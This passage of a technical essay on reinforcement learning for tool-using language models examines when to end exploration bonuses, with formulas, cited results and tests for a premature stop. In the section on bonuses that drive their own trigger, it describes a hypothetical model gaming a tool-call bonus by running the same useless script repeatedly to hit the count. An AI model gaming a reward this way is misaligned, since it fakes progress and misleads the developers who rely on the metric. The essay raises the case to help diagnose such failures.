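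The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each task or group of tasks, so that the bonus ends on the easy ones and continues on the hard ones. But this makes the measured success rates noisier, because each group gets only part of the data. A group with a true success rate of 70% has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80% over ten episodes, compared with a 7.9% chance over fifty.

A moving average can help by combining results from different points in training. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, use one for each training example to decide what a tool-using model should practise. (They schedule examples rather than a bonus.) After each pass through the data, they update:

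**new estimate = η × old estimate + (1 − η) × average reward in the latest attempts**

With η at 0.8 and four attempts per update, the estimate eventually becomes about as steady as an average of 36 attempts, but it reacts slowly. If the model suddenly goes from never solving a task to always solving it, the estimate takes seven updates to pass 75%. Liu and colleagues train for 15 passes, so a bonus tied to this estimate could last for almost half the run after the model had learned the task.

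They use these estimates because fixed thresholds become outdated as the policy improves. Examples that were usefully difficult at the start become easy, and a fixed range of difficulty soon covers few of the examples worth practising. Their range moves with the average difficulty, and they add some of the hardest examples above it.

On API-Bank, a test of tool calls, training on every example instead of only those in the moving range lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 66.7%. The moving range's benefit varied with the reward. It was 5.5 points with Liu and colleagues' reward, 4.4 with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and 1.0 with a third reward from earlier work. These comparisons support choosing examples by their current difficulty, but they don't isolate the advantage of a moving range over a fixed one.

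Examples outside the range keep their old estimates. This would be dangerous for a bonus, because a task could still count as solved long after the model had lost the ability to do it. A developer who ends the bonus on some tasks should keep testing them.

The size of the groups also matters. *ActiveSaddler* groups failures by their cause. When Park and colleagues grouped them by task category instead, successes on some tasks hid unsolved weaknesses in others, and the final score fell by 3.0 points on GAIA2 and 10.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Treating each task separately lowered the scores by 3.6 and 6.7 points respectively, because it split evidence about the same weakness between many tasks. The Terminal-Bench figures come from only 40 test tasks, so 10.8 points is about four tasks. Still, the result suggests setting a separate threshold for each skill rather than for each problem or broad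 subject.

### Plateaus

Ending the bonus when the success rate stops rising doesn't require choosing a target in advance, but it can end exploration too early. The success rate may have stopped rising because the policy has reached a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse although a better strategy exists further away. Ending the bonus then removes an incentive to explore that might have led the policy to that strategy.

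Progress on a new strategy can also be invisible in the overall success rate. Suppose a bonus keeps code at 20% of attempts, while the other 80% use text and succeed half the time. If the success rate of code attempts rises from 20% to 25% over ten training steps, the overall rate rises only from 44% to 45%. With 2,000 independent attempts at each measurement, chance alone changes the difference between two measurements by about 1.6 points, so this one-point rise would be hard to distinguish from noise. Measuring the success rate of code attempts separately would show the improvement more clearly.

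In *CDE*, models with a bonus improved more slowly at first than models without one, but later overtook them. Comparing the two early in training would have given a developer a reason to cancel the bonus when it was most useful.

A plateau can instead trigger more exploration. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) does this in a system where a language model writes reward functions for robots and other controllers. The system starts by exploring different designs, then refines the best one. After several rounds without improvement, it goes back to exploring for a limited number of rounds. Removing exploration lost most of the gain on a power-grid task, but made no difference on an easier traffic task where the controller received more frequent feedback.

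That search can return to exploring at little risk because it keeps the best reward function found so far. Training changes the policy itself, so a developer should save a copy of the current model before bringing back a bonus. The bonus's weight also has to be able to rise again, which a time-based schedule or *RBED*'s rule doesn't allow. EIPO, the constrained method from the section on novelty bonuses, allows this. So does reannealing, the approach named in the title of a 2020 paper, which raises exploration again after it has decayed.

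A returning bonus can reward a neglected strategy more often than the outcome reward does. If code succeeds in a fifth of attempts, a tool-call reward favours code five times as often as a reward for success, because it also rewards failed attempts. But the bonus works best before the strategy has become very rare, and if the model has stopped writing code completely, there are no calls left to reward.

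### When the bonus drives its own trigger

A tool-call count is an especially poor trigger for ending a tool-call bonus, because the bonus directly raises the count. If the bonus ends at an average of four calls per attempt, the model can reach that average by running the same useless script four times in each attempt. The bonus ends sooner if the model learns to collect it faster, even if the model hasn't learned to use the tool.

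Kim and colleagues tried a bonus with this kind of trigger built in. It comes from PixelReasoner, an earlier method for training models to inspect images, and pays for tool use only while tool use is below a target:

**reward = correctness + α × max(H − u, 0) × (1 if the attempt uses the tool, otherwise 0) + β × min(N − n, 0)**

Correctness is 1 or 0, u is the share of attempts at the question that use the tool, and H is the target share. The last term penalizes making more than N calls, where n is the number made. With α at 1 and H at 30%, an attempt that uses the tool earns an extra 0.20 when 10% of attempts use it and 0.05 when 25% do. The bonus stops when the share reaches 30% and returns if it falls below 30% again.

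In theory, this should raise tool use to the target and then stop influencing the model. In the experiment, tool use rose to nearly 100% within 20 training steps. Accuracy was only marginally higher than with the outcome reward alone, and it levelled off below what the model reached when Kim and colleagues encouraged entropy.

Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the rapid rise. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are correct and two of them use the tool. Those two get an advantage of +1.73 whether the remaining bonus is 0.05 or 0.5, so in such groups the bonus's effect doesn't weaken as tool use approaches the target. This can't explain a rise beyond the target, where the bonus is zero. That rise may happen because the trigger works separately for each question while all the questions share one network. As long as some questions remain below the target, the bonus on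 those can push up tool use on all of them. Kim and colleagues took H from the original method without giving its value, and if it was close to 100%, no further explanation is needed.

The count can reach its target without the skill improving. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer either by clicking on the screen or by calling tools. A bonus for tool calls greatly increased their use, but none of the 48 held-out tasks went from failure to lasting success. Counting only valid calls wouldn't have helped, because 98% to 100% of the calls ran without an error. The calls never achieved the intended result in 23 attempts at a complicated find-and-replace and 16 at converting a file's format. The software reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing and the file was unchanged.

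A trigger based on either number would have ended the bonus while the tools were still useless. Extending the bonus probably wouldn't have helped. *Screenshots or Tools?* attributes the problem to a lack of suitable training data, since two other ways of increasing tool use also left accuracy unchanged. A developer therefore needs to check the results of the tool calls to see whether they accomplish anything before ending or extending a bonus.

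The right number of calls varies even among models that use a tool well. After training with a context of 32,000 tokens, Qin and colleagues' two models averaged 7.1 and 4.4 turns with tool calls. The model that made fewer calls was more accurate, because it already reasoned well in text and mostly used code to check its work. Ending the bonus at five calls would suit the first model, but the second might never reach that threshold and would then keep receiving the bonus.

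A success-rate trigger can also fail to fire if the bonus is so large that the model makes more calls at the expense of correct answers. The bonus then keeps the success rate below the level that would end it. It is safer to combine the trigger with a latest step, at which the bonus ends regardless of the success rate, and an earliest step, before which a lucky result can't end it.

A bonus that returns whenever tool use drops can also cause harm. The most accurate model in the cropping experiment had almost stopped using the tool by the end. A bonus tied to a usage target could have kept it cropping images it could already understand uncropped.

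## Entropy and uncertainty as control signals, and tests for a premature stop

A developer who distrusts success rates and tool-call counts can watch the policy itself, and end the exploration bonus according to how varied or how unsure its choices are. The usual measure of variety is policy entropy, which for a language model is an average over the tokens it writes. At each token, the entropy is:

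**H = −(the sum, over all possible next tokens, of p × log p)**

Here p is the probability the model gives a token. H is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.50 when two tokens split it 80/20, and 0.69 when they split it evenly. Training computes these probabilities anyway, so measuring entropy requires no extra attempts or test problems. But entropy is also a proxy, because it measures how unpredictable the model's text is, and a model can write unpredictable text without trying a new strategy.

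### A ceiling on performance

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene, and that performance rises as it drops. One formula fitted the relation:

**R = −a × exp(H) + b**

R is the score on held-out problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Since the entropy H can't fall below 0, the score can't exceed b − a, and further training brings no improvement once H reaches 0. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the model scores 44% at H = 0.6, 53% at H = 0.3 and 60% at H = 0.

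According to a June 2025 blog summary with the same title, Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families with three training algorithms. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. A developer could therefore estimate a model's performance ceiling early and intervene before the model reaches it.

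Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours have the higher advantages. Suppose a model chooses text 80% of the time and code 20%, so the entropy of that choice is 0.50. If text does better and its share rises to 90%, entropy drops to 0.33. If code does better and its share rises to 30%, entropy rises to 0.61. Cui and colleagues found that favoured tokens had the higher advantages through most of training, so entropy kept falling. It falls in the same way whether text is really the better strategy or the model just hasn't practised code enough, so the fall alone can't show that exploration ended too early.

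Later work supports part of this account. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that entropy collapse is common in GRPO because the updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) explains that low entropy also limits the size of later updates, which makes a narrow policy hard to widen again.

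The ceiling seems to apply only to training that lets entropy fall unchecked. Cui and colleagues proposed a remedy, KL-Cov, which applies a KL penalty only to the tokens that contribute most to the fall. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in a training library's documentation, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which ordinary GRPO plateaued. KL-Cov's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was also higher than GRPO's, by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. With a and b unchanged, the formula would have predicted lower scores at the higher entropy, so it describes the usual course of one kind of training rather than a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance.

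In contrast, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better reasoning from a model rewarded only for lower entropy, without checking its answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes such conflicting results and asks whether entropy affects performance directly. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), mathematics scores suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large. A very random policy rarely produces an attempt worth learning from. A developer who uses entropy as a control signal therefore needs a target range, and must use something other than entropy to choose it.

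### Holding entropy at a target

Kim and colleagues, who encouraged entropy in their image-cropping model, first tried a fixed weight. A small weight did almost nothing, while larger ones destabilised training until the model mixed languages or repeated tokens in a loop. They switched to a feedback rule that sets the weight λ from the current entropy:

**λ = 0.03 × max(0.9 − H, 0)**

Training then maximises the usual objective plus λ × H. λ is 0.012 at H = 0.5, 0.003 at H = 0.8, and zero from H = 0.9 upwards. The entropy bonus therefore ends without anyone choosing the training step at which it should stop, and unlike a bonus on a fixed schedule, it returns if entropy falls below 0.9 again.

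A rule like this tends to hold entropy below its target. Suppose a weight of 0.012 is needed to offset the downward pull of ordinary training on entropy. Entropy then settles at 0.5, because the rule gives that weight only when entropy is 0.4 below the target. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional-integral control, which also responds to the accumulated shortfall, so the correction keeps growing until entropy reaches the target. It makes this correction by changing how much positive and negative examples count in the update. Better control doesn't make the target more meaningful, though. Kim and colleagues' rule also can't correct entropy that is too high, because it can only push entropy up.

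### High entropy without useful exploration

Evidence that entropy is a sign of exploration comes from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", when models check or correct their own work, and in rare solutions. But random text also has high entropy, and *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that simply maximising entropy often makes it explode, and the model then writes incoherent text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes one run in which entropy stayed up while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which entropy was low because the model was usefully sharpening its policy. It advises interpreting entropy together with validation results.

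Average token entropy is also a poor measure of uncertainty about an agent's actions. Kim and colleagues found that their model's uncertainty lay mostly in the reasoning before a crop, and less in the crop's coordinates. *ENVS* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, measures the entropy of actions instead. It samples eight actions in each state and groups them by type and approximate screen position. If four actions click one button and four click another, the entropy is one bit. Eight differently worded plans that all lead to the same click have an action entropy of zero.

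Tools add another distortion. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each tool result puts unfamiliar text into the model's context, which makes its next tokens more random. Suppose the model's entropy is 0.5 in ordinary reasoning but 1.7 in the 20% of its tokens that follow tool results. The average is 0.74, so the feedback rule would give a weight of 0.0048 instead of 0.012, a 60% cut, even though the model's ordinary reasoning was no more varied than before.

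### Rewarding more or less entropy after a tool call

Cao and colleagues treat the uncertainty after a tool call as an opportunity to explore. Their method, TAO-RL, selects the highest-entropy tokens that follow tool results and changes their advantages:

**new advantage = old advantage × (1 + α × how far the token's entropy is above average)**

The last factor is the token's distance from the average in standard deviations, and α sets the strength of the bonus. If α is 0.2 and a token is two standard deviations above average, an advantage of +0.5 becomes +0.7. An advantage of −0.5 becomes −0.7, so in a failed attempt the bonus discourages the uncertain choice more strongly. The bonus speeds up learning at these tokens in both directions rather than simply increasing exploration.

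TAO-RL also discards wrong attempts in which every tool call failed. This may protect exploration as much as the entropy term does, because training no longer penalizes the model for writing code in those attempts. The method beat its competitors on seven mathematics benchmarks, but that result can't be credited to the entropy term alone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward the opposite in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*. They compared the average entropy of a model's reasoning before and after each tool call, and had another language model judge whether the call was good. For one 8-billion-parameter model, entropy fell by 0.025 on average after good calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. A second model showed the same overall pattern, except that entropy rose very slightly after good search calls and fell very slightly after poor mathematics calls.

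They turned this into two rewards. The sparse one multiplies the answer's score by the share of calls that lowered entropy, or leaves the score alone if the model made no calls. A right answer after four calls, three of which lowered entropy, earns 0.75. A right answer after a single call that raised entropy earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, which is a harsh way to treat a first experiment with a tool. The dense reward gives each call the answer's score, plus a bonus if that call lowered entropy:

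| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sparse reward | 37.8% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense reward | 42.4% | 3.99 |
| Llama3.1-8B | GRPO | 36.4% | 2.02 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Sparse reward | 36.4% | 1.66 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dense reward | 39.0% | 3.60 |

The headline 72% reduction in calls is relative to the average of several baselines. The sparse reward reduced calls by only 17% or 18% relative to GRPO here. The dense reward, which used the same signal, roughly doubled the number of calls.

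The two approaches can both help because they reward different things. TAO-RL concentrates learning on the points where the model could continue in several ways, while Li and colleagues favour calls that reduce the model's uncertainty. Neither signal works as a rule for ending exploration. Entropy can fall after a search because the model found the right answer or because it became confident in a wrong one, and in either case it may not have tried a better strategy.

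### Exploring only where the agent is unsure

An agent can also decide at each step whether it needs more information. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, showed that exploring everywhere often lowers performance. They added plain exploration to four training methods at three model sizes, and success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of smartphone tasks, fell in eight of the twelve cases.

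Their agent writes down what it wants to find out and keeps a memory of what it has seen. A second model estimates how useful a given memory is for completing the task from the current state, and the reward compares two such estimates:

**exploration reward = max(value of current memory, γ² × value of memory with the new observation added)**

The discount is γ² because exploring takes two steps, one to look and one to use what the agent saw. With γ at 0.9, γ² is 0.81. If the current memory has a value of 0.7, a new observation has to raise that value above 0.86 for exploring to be worthwhile. If the memory has a value of only 0.3, raising it above 0.37 is enough, so the agent explores mainly where it knows too little.

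The largest version completed 76.0% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation, compared with 61.3% for the best other training method. It also mattered that actions were compared with others of the same kind. An exploratory action earns less reward than the action that finishes the task, so grouping them together gives the exploratory one a low advantage even when it was essential. When Hua and colleagues mixed the two kinds of action, exploration and performance rose at first and then collapsed. They put the extra training overhead at about 30% in one part of the paper and under 15% in another.

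Hua and colleagues chose a learned estimate because entropy doesn't faithfully reflect information gain. An agent can be unsure about an action that would teach it nothing. But the estimate is also a proxy, and if it overrates what the agent already knows, the agent stops exploring too soon. The estimate is learned from the agent's own attempts, which provide little basis for valuing information that matters only to a strategy the agent has never tried. The agent's confidence is not a reliable check on these errors. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more a model's entropy collapses, the less its confidence matches its accuracy.

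### A schedule that ends by itself

A value-of-information schedule explores for as long as what the agent might learn is worth more than what exploring costs. Bodin, Kreusser and colleagues (2026), in *SABLE*, developed one for Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model chooses which design to test next because every test is expensive. Each new design combines directions the model has already tested with a fresh one. If the fresh part has size t, between 0 and 1, the familiar part has size √(1 − t²), and the schedule picks the t that maximises:

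**√(1 − t²) × √I + h × √(I + ct² / (1 + ct²))**

I is the information gained so far, h is the number of tests left after this one, and c is an assumption about how clearly a test reveals the effect of a new direction. The first term is the value of using existing knowledge now, and the second is the value of knowing more in all the remaining tests.

The first test is all exploration, and t never rises after that. Once the model has some information, exploration continues only while:

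**I < h × c**

I never falls, and h drops by one with every test. Once the condition fails, it can't become true again, so exploration can't restart. The schedule depends only on the budget and c, so a developer can compute it before the first test, and a lucky result can't end exploration early.

With a budget of 100 tests and c = 10, at least 91 tests include some exploration, and t is about 0.5 halfway through. With c = 100,000, 99 tests include some exploration, but t is only about 0.06 halfway through. If c is too high for a noisy problem, the schedule makes fresh parts that are too small to measure but still counts them as information, so exploration continues almost to the end while the model learns very little. If c is too low, the fresh parts are larger than necessary, and each test makes less use of what the model has learned. Bodin and colleagues describe a 40-test check that compares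 how the result changes over small and larger steps.

A wrong test budget causes a different error. The schedule guarantees that exploration can't restart, which is a drawback if the developer adds tests after exploration has ended. It assigns all the added tests to familiar directions, and exploration resumes only if the developer recomputes the schedule.

Bodin and colleagues also compared the schedule with rules that rely on the statistical model's own uncertainty. These are the best values found on three test functions that depart increasingly from the straight-line relation the model assumes (higher is better):

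| What sets the amount of exploration | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual rule, using the model's uncertainty | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| A schedule based on the model's estimate of noise | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| The precomputed schedule | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The model treated structure it couldn't represent as noise, and under the usual rule exploration soon fell almost to zero. A poor estimate of uncertainty had stopped exploration prematurely, without any explicit decision to end it. The result doesn't carry over directly to a tool-call bonus, for which there is no established way to choose c.

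### Branching from the checkpoint

Since every signal for ending exploration can be wrong, a developer needs a way to check the decision afterwards. The most direct test trains two copies of the model from the checkpoint (the saved model) at which the bonus ended. One copy trains without the bonus for, say, 150 steps. The other keeps the bonus for the first 100 steps and trains without it for the last 50. The developer then compares the two on held-out tasks.

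The final stretch without the bonus is essential. While the second copy still has the bonus, it may make needless calls that lower its success rate, or it may still be practising a strategy that hasn't paid off yet. The comparison should be between policies that both train for the outcome reward alone:

| Result once neither copy has the bonus | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The copy with the longer bonus solves more tasks | The original stop was premature |
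| Both solve about the same number | More of this bonus wouldn't have helped |
| The copy with the longer bonus solves fewer | The extra bonus did harm, or cost useful training time |

Kim and colleagues nearly ran this test when they stopped encouraging entropy after step 60 in one run. But they kept encouraging it throughout the other run, so the comparison can't separate the lasting benefit of exploration from its immediate effect.

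A single pair of copies can easily mislead. Suppose the longer bonus raises the chance that a run learns to code well from 20% to 70%. In 56% of pairs, only the copy with the longer bonus will learn. In 38%, both copies will learn or both will fail, and in 6%, only the copy with the shorter bonus will learn. Three copies of each are much more informative but require a lot more training. If the original run took 300 steps and the bonus ended at step 150, five more copies at 150 steps each add 750 steps, two and a half times the original training.

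A tie is also hard to interpret if the strategy had almost disappeared before the bonus ended, because the bonus then has little to reward in either copy. Branching again from an earlier checkpoint would show whether the bonus had already become too weak by then. Even so, the test compares only the kinds of exploration the developer tries, so it can't reveal a strategy that none of them reaches.

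### Tests that need no further training

A cheaper test compares pass@k at the checkpoint where the bonus ended with pass@k later in training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, made a similar comparison before and after reinforcement learning, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes:

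| Model and puzzle | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@8, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Sokoban | 16.3% → 25.6% | 47.3% → 34.0% |
| 1.5B, FrozenLake | 17.2% → 22.1% | 49.2% → 30.7% |
| 0.5B, Sokoban | 5.5% → 16.9% | 25.8% → 35.9% |

In the first two rows, the policy succeeds more often on one attempt but solves fewer puzzles when given eight attempts, which is the warning sign. Both figures rose in the third row, as they did in ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop, so this narrowing isn't inevitable.

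A fall in pass@k doesn't show what would have prevented it. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's poor understanding of unfamiliar puzzles. They first trained the model to describe the current state and predict the next one, then applied reinforcement learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@8 on Sokoban reached 69.5%. A longer exploration bonus might not have helped a model that couldn't interpret the board.

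The compute required is moderate. Making 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks takes 32,000 attempts per checkpoint, about as many as 16 training steps use in Qin and colleagues' mathematics set-up.

Pass@k, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign of how many solution paths a model covers, can stay high even when the model solves everything the same way. A developer can measure coverage of successful paths directly by sorting the successful attempts at each task by method and calculating the entropy of that distribution. If six successes use text and two use code, the entropy is 0.81 bits, equivalent to about 1.8 equally common methods. If all eight use text, the entropy is zero, equivalent to one method. Counting only successes keeps incoherent text and failed loops out of the measure.

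If coverage falls after the bonus ends, the model is losing methods it used before. That is harmless when the lost method was worse, so the developer should also compare the methods on hard tasks. If coverage was low all along, the model may never have learned the alternative. People or another language model must sort the attempts by method, and the result depends on what counts as a different method. Two wordings of one calculation should count as one. The sample can also miss rare methods, since a method used in 0.5% of attempts has a 73% chance of being absent from a sample of 64.

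Finally, the developer can remove the tool at test time and rerun the same tasks. If the success rate falls, the tool was helping, although part of the fall may come from an unfamiliar prompt. If it rises, the tool calls were hurting performance. If nothing changes, the model may never have learned to use the tool, the tasks may not need it, or the model may have learned from the tool and no longer need it. This test requires only one more evaluation, but it can't distinguish between those three explanations.

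An unchanged score could be misleading for a model like Kim and colleagues' best one, which hardly used the cropping tool by the end of training but had benefited from it earlier. To find out whether the tool still matters for learning, a developer has to train two copies further from the checkpoint, with the tool banned in one. This takes as much compute as the branching test.
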